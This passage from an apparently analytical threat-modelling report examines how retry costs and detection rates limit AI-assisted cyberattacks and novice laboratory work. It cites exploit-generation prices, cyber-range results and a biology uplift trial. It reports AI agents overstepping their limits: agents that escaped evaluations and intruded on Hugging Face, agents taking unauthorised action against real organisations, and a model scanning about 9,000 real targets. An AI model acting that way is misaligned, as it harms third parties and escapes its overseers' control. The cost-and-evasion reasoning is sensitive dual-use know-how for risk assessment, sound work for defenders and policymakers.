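This difference matters to an old argument about offenders' attitudes to risk. Becker cites early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of punishment did. He inferred that offenders like taking risks. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, show that this doesn't follow if more enforcement also stops more crimes before they are complete. Even people who dislike risk may then respond more to the probability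 of punishment than to its severity, because a higher probability also makes them less likely to gain from the crime.

Whether the law punishes failed attempts also matters. When p is 5%, 19 in 20 of this actor's attempts fail, and those would carry no legal risk if the law punished only completed crimes. Shavell (1990) argues in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* that punishing attempts that cause no harm therefore increases deterrence.

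### Where the assumptions break down

The detection probability, d, is unlikely to stay constant. Defenders who ignore one odd event may investigate the tenth, and a login page that locks at the third failure has a d of zero for the first two failures and 100% for the third. When d changes, the analyst must multiply the chances of escaping detection at each failure. Suppose d is 2% for the first failure and rises by two percentage points with each further failure. It averages 10% over the first nine failures, but ten attempts give a 31% chance of success, compared with 27% at a constant 10%, because the risk is lower at the start. With the values of V, c and L used above, the actor would stop after twelve attempts, because the expected cost of the thirteenth would exceed its expected benefit.

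The actor can also influence d. *Defense in Depth* (2019) assumes that defenders detect an intruder at a steady rate, so the risk from an attempt depends on that rate multiplied by the attempt's length. At a rate of 1% a day, a ten-day attempt has about a 9.5% chance of detection and a one-day attempt about 1%. At a fixed rate, shorter attempts are less risky, but Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Working at half speed doubles the exposure time, so it reduces the risk of detection only if it cuts the daily rate by more than half. Working slowly also leaves time for fewer attempts.

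Capture may come after success as well as after failure. Klick and Mungan observe that the standard economic model assumes offenders already have their gains when they are caught, and usually keep them. Their own model allows for failed attempts and for gains that the authorities take back. Let e be the chance of capture after a success and a the share of the gain that the actor then loses. With the same penalty for failed and completed crimes, and with c added, the condition becomes

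pV(1 − ea) > c + (1 − p)dL + peL

In the earlier example, a 50% chance of being caught after succeeding, and losing the whole gain, would lower the expected gain to $250 and raise the expected cost to $250. On average, the actor would do no better by trying than by doing nothing.

Catching an attacker after the attack may deter them, but it can't undo the harm, so an analyst who counts these late arrests as part of d will set the upper limit on success too low. On a pathway with several steps, detection is in time if it comes before the last step. For example, defenders who discover an intruder after the break-in but before the extortion have still prevented the extortion.

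Actors may not know d. A review of deterrence research from NSI (2025) reports that perceived and actual risk often differ widely and that behaviour follows perceived risk. The deterrence condition should therefore use the actor's estimate of d, while the formula for success needs the true value. Suppose L is $20,000, the true d is 10% and the actor believes it is 1%. The actor expects a cost of $200 and a gain of $500, and so goes ahead, although the true expected cost is $1,910. The actor still has up to a 34% chance of causing the harm.

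Experience can correct such beliefs, but perhaps slowly. Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart, in *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, note that economic models of crime typically assume offenders know their chance of capture, and build a model in which offenders learn it. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, estimated that an arrest after one crime raised a person's perceived chance of capture by 6.3% compared with no arrest. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, followed about 1,300 serious juvenile offenders for seven years and found that a high likelihood of detection and arrest can reduce reoffending, though only for some. These young offenders differ in many ways from someone running AI agents against a company's network, so the studies are better evidence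 for the general point about beliefs than for any particular number.

Analysts are often unsure of d too. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) uses expert judgement to estimate that an attacker who floods a website with traffic has a 0.2% chance of detection per attack, and it treats that figure as uncertain. It puts the attacker's average loss on detection at €2.43 million, mostly from a ban on doing business, so even a 0.2% chance means an expected loss of almost €4,900 per attack. An attacker without a legitimate business would lose much less.

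Replacing an uncertain d with its average underestimates the chance of success. Suppose p is 5% and d is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. With unlimited attempts, the actor's chance of success is 84% in the first case and 22% in the second, which averages to 53%. Using the average d of 10% would give 34%.

A group can spread its attempts over several members. If five people run separate campaigns, each with a 34% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Ten people who make one attempt each have a 40% chance, the same as if there were no detection, because capture removes only someone who has already finished. These figures assume that detecting one member leaves the others free to continue. If the first detection closes the route for everyone, the group is back to the 34% limit of a single actor. Lohn's model treats an attacker who returns after detection as a new attacker,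 and it leaves out the protection that repairs after one attack give against later ones. For a threat model, the size of the group therefore matters less than whether one member's failure exposes the others or blocks their route.

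## Retrying software attacks

Judging by the prices evaluators have published, retrying a failed software attack is very cheap when the attacker works on a private copy of the target. On a live system, a failure may also alert the owner or close off the attacker's way in, and either loss can be far larger than the bill for the AI model. Even so, writers on AI and hacking often treat a failed attack as free. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), for example, states that agents can probe thousands of targets "at almost no additional cost".

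### Work on a copy

An attacker can carry out much of an attack on their own machine. They install the software the victim uses, look for a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. If an attempt fails, they lose only some time and the fee for using the model.

Irregular published prices for two of its challenges. In one, the target misuses an encryption scheme. In the other, the agent has to move between machines and exploit a publicly known flaw. The costs of failed runs below follow from Irregular's other figures.

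| Challenge | Success rate | Average run | Successful run | Failed run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | about $3.83 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a public flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | about $41.60 | $965 |

Failed runs cost more than successful ones because they can continue to the step limit, which Irregular set at 100 for the first challenge and 1,000 for the second. On the second challenge, a failure cost almost six times as much as a success, and failures made up over 99% of the $965.

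An attacker could lower this cost by stopping runs sooner. If every success on the second challenge came before the run had cost $15, stopping all runs at $15 would cut the cost per success to about $350 at most. Even if this limit lost half the successes, the cost per success would be about $710.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured how much money and time AI agents needed to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The average cost was $4.00 to $4.70 per case, including failures. At the Medium setting, the most expensive success cost $14.30 and the most expensive failure $31.30. The slowest success took about two hours and the slowest failure five. At the XHigh setting, every success came within 34 minutes. A one-hour limit would have lost only two successes, both at Medium.

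Failed attempts don't always cost more than successful ones. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), an agent looked for flaws in JavaScript packages at an average cost of nine cents per package. Packages it exploited cost about the same as the others, so stopping early would have saved little. The average cost per working exploit was lower, at five cents, because one package could yield several.

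Irregular's figure of $965 per success is a rough estimate. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 runs would produce a rate of 4.16%. If that is what happened, the true success rate could be between about 0.1% and 21%, and the cost per success between $190 and $38,000. Many criminals could afford the lower half of that range, but fewer could afford the top.

Costs were much lower in other tests. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* covers ten test websites with flaws modelled on real incidents. In the second half of 2025, three AI models each solved the same nine. Counting failed runs, six of these cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10. The bounties companies pay people for reporting the flaws ran as high as $27,500.

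*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives newer figures for Cybench, one of the capture-the-flag collections that Wei and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.1% of its runs, at a cost of $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, succeeded in 76.1% of runs with a spending limit of $0.80 per run and in 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. These prices apply only to models that will attempt the challenges, and Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its runs.

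The prices published by Wiz Research and Irregular also exclude the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to supervise it. Building the agent is a one-off expense, but supervision can add to the cost of every retry.

A usable copy may also be hard to make. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds software with flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue and writes exploits for those flaws. Successful attempts cost about $2 and took about 18 minutes, while failed ones cost up to $4 and took up to 35 minutes. According to *FORGE* (2026), CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 flaws at an average of $2.77 per flaw, or about $5.40 per success if that average covers all 841.

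CVE-GENIE failed to set up the software in 110 of the 841 cases. Another 198 reached the limit of 45 minutes or $5. A larger budget might let some of the 198 succeed, but it wouldn't help with the other 110 unless someone solved the set-up problem first.

Some failures on the test websites also had a shared cause. In the one challenge that no model solved, the answer was in public code repositories, but the agents attacked the website in every run. Wiz Research and Irregular describe a real investigation in which an agent had to find out how an intruder had entered a company's system. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour without success, all within the part of the system that its instructions described. A human investigator then searched more broadly and found the entry point in about five minutes. More runs with the same instructions would probably have failed in the same way.

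### Searching for unknown flaws

An attacker can use a publicly known flaw only against victims who haven't installed the patch. To find a new flaw, the attacker has to pay for a search without knowing where one is or whether one exists.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues priced such a search in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Smart contracts suit retries unusually well. An agent can work on an exact copy because the code and balances are public, and a successful theft immediately shows up as a larger balance. The researchers tested exploits only in simulation.

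Xiao and colleagues started with 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave ten models eight runs each at every contract and counted each model's best result. Together the models exploited 207 contracts. The other 198 withstood 80 runs each, which suggests that many had obstacles that repetition alone wouldn't overcome. Newer models gained less from extra runs than models from a year earlier, which the researchers attribute to newer models finding the best approach in fewer tries.

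The researchers then tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 made one run at each, costing $1.22 a run and $3,476 in total. It found two new flaws, at an average cost of $1,738. Together, the exploits would have brought in $3,694, an average profit of $109 each. If GPT-5 had missed either flaw, the scan would have lost money. With only two finds, the true average cost could plausibly lie between about $480 and $14,400.

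Scanning one more contract therefore cost almost nothing, but the costs added up over the whole scan. Running the agent eight times on every contract would cost about $27,800, and the attacker would need about 15 finds of the same value to break even. Choosing targets better would help more, since most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Costs are also falling. The number of tokens needed for a working exploit fell by roughly two-thirds over four generations of Claude models, released within about six months.

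Searches of larger programs cost more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of Anthropic's model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network.

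The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. An attacker who needed a flaw that serious should expect to pay closer to $20,000. The search also produced several dozen less serious findings, and an attacker who could use any of them would have paid a few hundred dollars for each.

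The researchers asked the agent in each of the thousand runs to focus on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. This kept the agents from finding the same flaw hundreds of times. It also means that one success in a thousand runs isn't an estimate of p, the per-attempt success rate, for someone who keeps searching the same file.

The agents' findings were also easy to verify, because a standard tool detects the memory errors they were looking for. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen it give a false positive. They used the same method on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and found several important flaws in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. Even so, Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. An attacker wouldn't have to report the flaws but would still have to work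 out which ones were useful.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit takes further attempts. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) cites a project by Anthropic and Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, that spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 per exploit. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 exploits. If the number of attempts was similar and each cost ten times as much, the cost per exploit still fell about ninefold. For this task, a better model helped far more than further retries with the old one would have.

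*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) reports a similar experiment with a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ten runs each, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

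The hardest task needed a longer run, which took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan had four agents working at once, so the total cost was closer to $150. These prices may not apply to a major browser, because QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox.

### Attacks on live systems

Irregular describes four conditions that make failures cheap on a live system:

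- The attacker can target many systems at once.
- A failed attempt leaves the target unchanged and the route open.
- The attacker faces few consequences, because victims struggle to prove who was responsible.
- Defenders have to pick out real threats from failed attempts and ordinary traffic, which can cost more than the attack.

These conditions suit a criminal group that will take any victim, but not a skilled actor, often a state or state-aligned group, that attacks a particular defended system. Irregular argues that such an actor may care more about a high chance of success within a few attempts than about cost.

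Detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Irregular would treat its $965 challenge as practically solved, since an attacker can keep paying for runs until one works. But if the owner of a live system had a 10% chance of ending the campaign after each failure, the same 4.16% success rate would give the attacker at most about a 30% chance of success, whatever the budget. Detection matters less for challenges like the test websites. On three of them, models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, so four or five runs would usually be enough. Wiz Research and Irregular think so few repeats are unlikely to raise an alarm, but they didn't measure this.

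Heelan divides the tasks in an intrusion by whether an agent can do the searching offline. The agent can develop an exploit on a copy of the target, then use it on the real one. It can't work out entirely offline how to break in with the exploit, move between machines, keep access or take data out. Part of that search has to happen inside the victim's network, where one wrong action may end the whole operation.

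Heelan says the QuickJS experiment provides less information about these four tasks. He suggests watching, as an indirect sign, whether companies succeed in selling autonomous agents that keep a business's computer systems running. This work also requires an agent to avoid irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the main database. If these agents succeed, similar ones could probably operate inside a victim's network too.

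The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of this work in simulated networks called cyber ranges. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed the same range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With only ten attempts for each version, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. The later version also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

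A 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. But the ranges are small networks with no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts, and the agent starts with access to them. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and plans to add active defences.

Even a small chance of detection at each step could make retries much less useful, because the failed attempts also got far into the network. If the three successful attempts completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven completed about 18 each. Suppose each completed step carried a 2% chance of detection, a figure invented for illustration. Defenders would then stop about 30% of the attempts that ended after 18 steps, and 48% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker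 would have only about a 31% chance of completing the attack before being detected.

Attackers don't necessarily need a model that a company controls. Vauda reports in *Failure got cheap* that AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step range once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That many attempts would be practical on a private copy, but would be a lot of activity to hide in a real network.

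A few tests have included defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 matches between pairs of AI teams, each with some agents attacking the other team's systems and others defending its own. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, while the defenders found flaws in their own systems in 60.9% and repaired them in 54.3%. Defenders could therefore close a route before the attacker retried it. The percentages measure different tasks, so they don't show that defence is twice as easy as attack.

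Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, once an automated defender began closing routes and changing rules during the attack. Alias Robotics built the defender, so the result needs independent confirmation. Still, both tests suggest that results from undefended ranges overstate what retries could achieve against an active defender.

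### Exploits that lose value with use

Using an exploit can reveal it. If the victim studies the attack and tells the software's maker, a patch may stop the exploit from working anywhere. *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes the risk of losing an exploit with two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that an exploit will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence is the chance that it will still work then if the owner waits. High persistence and low stealth favour saving the exploit for an important occasion, while low persistence favours using it soon.

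The same two probabilities give a rough price for each live attempt. Let S be stealth, P be persistence and R the cost of replacing the exploit. On average, using it costs an extra

(P − S) × R

If P is 98%, S is 88% and R is $20,000 (about the cost of the OpenBSD search), each use costs $2,000 in lost value. The average run in that search cost about $20. So an attacker might retry freely while looking for a flaw but be reluctant to retry once the exploit is ready.

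The loss is much larger for the most valuable exploits. Vauda reports that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offers up to $3 million for a complete attack on the Chrome browser and up to $7 million for one on iPhones. With the same P and S, each use of a $3 million exploit would cost $300,000 on average.

Waiting is also risky for an attacker, because someone else may use the flaw first and leave nothing to steal. This happened with both of the new smart-contract flaws that Xiao and colleagues' agents found. Four days after the agents found one, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. Someone else used the other to rescue the money at risk and return it to its owners.

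An attacker loses almost nothing by using a public flaw, since the maker already knows about it. The attacker can try the same exploit on one unrepaired system after another. Fewer systems remain vulnerable as owners install the repair, but this would happen whether or not the attacker tried.

### How long failures go unnoticed

A July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left an unusually detailed record of failed actions. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes AI agents that broke in through its dataset-processing system, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. Vauda reports that the agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an internal evaluation.

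*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes the company's later reconstruction. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about 160 an hour on average, and puts the time inside Hugging Face's systems at roughly two and a half days. Elastic, a security company, gives the same dates and count. According to Vauda, most of the actions achieved nothing.

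Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring connected warning signs from the agents' activity and exposed the intrusion, but Vauda reports that the monitoring system rated the alert too low to wake the staff on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An alert that nobody acts on doesn't count towards d, the detection probability, because the campaign continues.

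In this case, d was very low for each failed action. Even if Hugging Face could see only 4,400 of the failures, a quarter of all recorded actions, a 1-in-1,000 chance that each one ended the campaign would have left it about a 1% chance of surviving them all. This per-action estimate can't be used as d for a whole attempt, because an action may be a single command and an attempt may contain hundreds. The case is also unrepresentative, because timelines are rarely published for intrusions that defenders stop early.

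When Hugging Face did respond, it closed the routes the agents had used, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Another attempt would have had to start almost from the beginning, whereas for days before that, a failure had set the agents back very little. A constant d doesn't capture this sudden change.

Failed actions can help an attacker by hiding the successful ones. Vauda describes the successful path as buried among thousands of failures. According to Vauda, OpenAI used three million hours of computing time on specialised chips to investigate the incident. Experts consulted by *Fortune* valued that time at $4 million to $15 million. More spending doesn't always improve an investigation much. In *Beyond Success Rate*, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit raised its score on security investigations only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

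Two AISI reports give further evidence on detection. In a test on a replica of AISI's own cloud systems, a basic commercial alerting system, one of at least two monitoring systems in use, flagged none of the agents' activity. Separately, AISI gave agents a security challenge 122 times, and in ten runs they took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Here the organisation running the agents raised the alarm, but criminals running their own agents would have no reason to stop them.

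Vauda also summarises a July 2026 disclosure by Anthropic, which searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving real systems. In one, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one and stopped when it identified the target as real. This single case fits Irregular's description of an attacker who relies on the number of targets. A success rate of one in 9,000 may be enough for an attacker who will accept any victim, though it would be useless against a specific one.

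### Which retries are cheap

An attacker developing an exploit for a public flaw on a working copy of the software can retry for almost nothing. Measured costs range from a few cents to about $10 for many tasks, and reach around $1,000 for some harder ones. The attacker also loses little by trying the exploit on many interchangeable victims, as long as the victims don't share warnings and the attacker doesn't fear arrest.

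Published searches for new flaws cost between about $3,500 and $20,000, which a criminal group could pay more easily than a novice. The price of a single run understates the cost of a search, because the attacker also has to pay for all the runs that find nothing.

An attacker who retries against a particular, well-defended system risks being detected and losing the exploit, which is especially serious if the exploit is hard to replace. Cheaper AI hardly changes this, since these risks outweigh the AI bill. The same campaign can include thousands of attempts on a copy of the system and only a few on the live target, so an analyst needs a separate k, the number of attempts, for each.

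An ordinary company with some monitoring but no one watching overnight is harder to classify. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that such a company might miss thousands of failed actions, while the matches between AI teams suggest that an active defender can close a route quickly. Until there are tests with realistic defences, it is safer to assume that an attacker can make several attempts against such a company than that the first failure ends the campaign.

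## Retrying laboratory work

Laboratory work allows far fewer retries than an attack on a private copy of a program. In the largest trial so far, people who succeeded at a task typically needed two to eight attempts, while a search for software flaws can take a thousand runs.

### What a failed attempt uses up

The most obvious loss from a failed attempt is materials, many of which are perishable or single-use. A failure can also destroy the product of an earlier step, which the person then has to make again. Equipment also limits retries, because an instrument in use for one attempt isn't available for another. Running attempts side by side therefore takes more equipment as well as more materials.

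Time is often the tighter limit, partly because a failure may not show until the end. Suppose a procedure has five stages of three days each, and each stage works 80% of the time, so all five work in about 33% of attempts. If the result is visible only at the end, every attempt takes 15 days and a success takes about 46 days on average. If the person can check each stage and start over at the first failure, the average falls to about 31 days.

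Someone who has to replace spoiled material places more orders, and a supplier, a delivery company and a bank may each have a record of them. Rerunning a private copy of software doesn't require another order.

Work with dangerous material also carries a risk of accident, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the risk is 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one accident in ten attempts is 18%. An accident can injure the person or make the workspace unusable. It can also attract the attention of doctors, neighbours or the police, which adds to d, the detection probability.

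### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on laboratory attempts comes from a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges about biology.

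Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which procedures and materials to use. Of the five tasks, cell culture, DNA assembly and production of a harmless virus formed the core sequence. The other two were accurate pipetting and measurement of RNA. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff measured the samples against fixed criteria without knowing which group each came from.

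Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the median numbers of attempts come from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Succeeded, internet | Succeeded, AI | Median attempts to succeed, internet | Median attempts to succeed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
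| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The trial does not rule out an effect of AI, because so few people finished the core sequence that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

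Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, which were almost twice and about five times the actual rates, respectively. Threat models often rely on expert judgement for p, the per-attempt success rate, so their values of p for laboratory steps could also be too high.

### What the attempt counts leave out

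The table's medians of about two attempts for the three hardest tasks can describe only the participants who succeeded. More than 80% never completed these tasks, so they have no number of attempts to success. The medians therefore don't show that a novice can complete the tasks in about two attempts. Hong and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but their figures for time support it. They could give no median time to success for these tasks because fewer than half of all participants succeeded.

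A time limit makes the problem worse because it excludes anyone who would have succeeded later. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success and everyone has time for four attempts. About 19% of people would succeed, and their median number of attempts would be two. Without the limit, people would need 20 attempts on average to succeed, and someone who wanted a 95% chance of success would have to plan for 59.

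A different group could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose 21% of people succeed in 40% of their attempts, while everyone else keeps making a mistake that rules out success. With four attempts each, about 18% of the whole group succeed, and the median number of attempts they need is again two. Doubling the number of attempts would raise the success rate to 34% in the first group but to 21% in the second. To tell the two groups apart, an analyst needs to know how many attempts the unsuccessful people made and why they failed.

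The participants' notebooks give part of the answer for DNA assembly. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the last attempt of each person in the AI group. Of the 60 people who had requested materials, 27 used the wrong inputs in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so those 31 could not have succeeded however careful their bench work was.

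Of the other 29 people, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had used the right inputs and method and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the bench work. Still, judging from the notebooks, many participants seem to have resembled those in the second group, for whom repeating the same attempt is useless.

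People who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at another. In the internet group, 14 people completed DNA assembly and nine completed virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, one or two people would have completed both, but five did. In the AI group, about two would have been expected to complete both, and four did. Anyone who completed both had also finished the core sequence, because virus production was open only to those who had succeeded at cell culture. Multiplying the average success rates would therefore have predicted about four completions of the core sequence across the trial, but there were nine. The numbers are small, but a threat model built on the average novice could underestimate what the most able novices can do.

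AI had its clearest effect on cell culture. People with AI typically needed three attempts instead of four, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. Needing fewer attempts saves time as well as money. Suppose an attempt takes a week and costs $500, and AI raises the chance of success from 25% to 33%. The average cost of a success falls from $2,000 to $1,500, and the average time from four weeks to three. Cutting the price of an attempt to $375 would save the same amount of money, but a success would still take four weeks on average. For someone with only two weeks, AI would raise the chance of at least one success from 44% to 56%, while cheaper attempts would leave it at 44%.

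Finishing one task sooner also left more time for the next. The observation period lasted about 53 days. Half the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31 and half the internet group by day 45, so a typical person with AI had about 22 days left for virus production, compared with eight for a typical person without it. When successive steps share a limited amount of time, the time spent on one affects how many attempts are possible at the next, so an analyst shouldn't set the number of attempts for each step separately.

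### What the trial paid for

Retries in the trial cost participants very little. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. For DNA assembly, they could send in several samples a day and get sequencing results within 24 hours. Someone working alone would have to find and pay for the laboratory, the materials and a way to check the product.

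The participants were also working legally on low-risk material, and Active Site notes that safety officers supervised them throughout. They had no reason to give up after an accident or a question from a suspicious supplier, as a real actor might.

The trial also kept the tasks separate. Active Site supplied the DNA needed for virus production, so participants didn't have to make it. Those who failed at the later task therefore never had to repeat the earlier one, though they might on a real pathway.

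Other features of the trial made success harder. Participants had 156 hours, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, which is about four weeks of full-time work. A person working full time for a year would have about 13 times as many hours, though only six or seven times as many weeks for cells to grow. Participants also couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help.

The trial's attempt counts therefore don't transfer directly to a threat model. Someone with less support might make fewer attempts in eight weeks, and someone with more time could make many more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

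Repeating the trial is expensive too. METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities and collaborated on the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant (METR, 2026). That figure includes designing the study and recruiting participants, so it isn't the cost of retrying the laboratory work. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, since companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

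No comparable trial has yet tested novices with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and give better answers to poorly written questions. The researchers therefore expect that future trials could find a larger effect. But they tested only the models' advice, so the size of the effect on laboratory work is still unknown.

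### Advice that only bench work can check

A user can cheaply ask an AI model the same laboratory question a hundred times. Heelan's tests on QuickJS cost about $1 per million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer costs one cent, and even at fifty times the price it would cost 50 cents. But the user still has to find out which answers are right. OpenAI notes that researchers can check mathematical ideas rigorously without physical experiments, but that most advances in biology depend on laboratory work.

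Novices have trouble judging the models' answers. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, recalls that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The article also reports that, on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap between novices with AI and models alone may come from differences between the models used, but it also suggests that novices lose much of the value of good advice by asking the wrong questions or choosing the wrong answers.

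Newer models still make many mistakes when they plan laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can produce complete plans for routine DNA work. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, produced an acceptable plan in 27.0% of attempts. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it produced at least one acceptable plan for 36 tasks (72%). The simple formula for pass@k predicts 96%, so the failures cluster on hard tasks, as they do in software.

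Even on those 36 tasks, the user would have ten plans and might not know which were sound. Suppose three of the ten are sound and the user tests them in the lab in random order. If the lab work itself never fails, finding a sound plan takes 2.75 tests on average. At three weeks per test, that is about eight weeks of lab work, whereas producing the ten plans takes almost no effort.

Unreliable bench work makes this even harder. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of being sound, and a novice carries out a sound plan successfully only 40% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the plan was sound falls only to about 20%, so the novice can't tell whether to repeat the plan or discard it.

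An experienced biologist can rule out many bad plans without testing them in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* attributes few of the failures to missing basic knowledge. Most of the errors that ruined plans were ones an expert would routinely check for. An expert can therefore make good use of ten plans, while a novice may be no better off than with one. If models learn to check their own plans reliably, novices will benefit more from having several plans, and fewer bad plans will be tried in the laboratory.

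Some plans pass every check available before laboratory testing and still fail. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. After filtering the designs by computer, they made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. About 95% of the tested designs therefore failed, even though experts had produced them with specially trained models. Producing more designs would have taken little extra effort, but testing them would have required more synthesis and laboratory work.

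Researchers disagree about how long a lack of practical skill will hold novices back. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They estimate that learning to run a complete procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years.

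The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues, who are probably right that inexperience with basic techniques is a weak barrier on its own. Around 80% of participants mastered pipetting and more than half succeeded at cell culture. But success was much lower on the later tasks, where people had to choose materials as well as handle them. Learning why an attempt failed takes longer than learning basic techniques, and a person who doesn't know why may repeat the same mistake on every retry.

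### Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures

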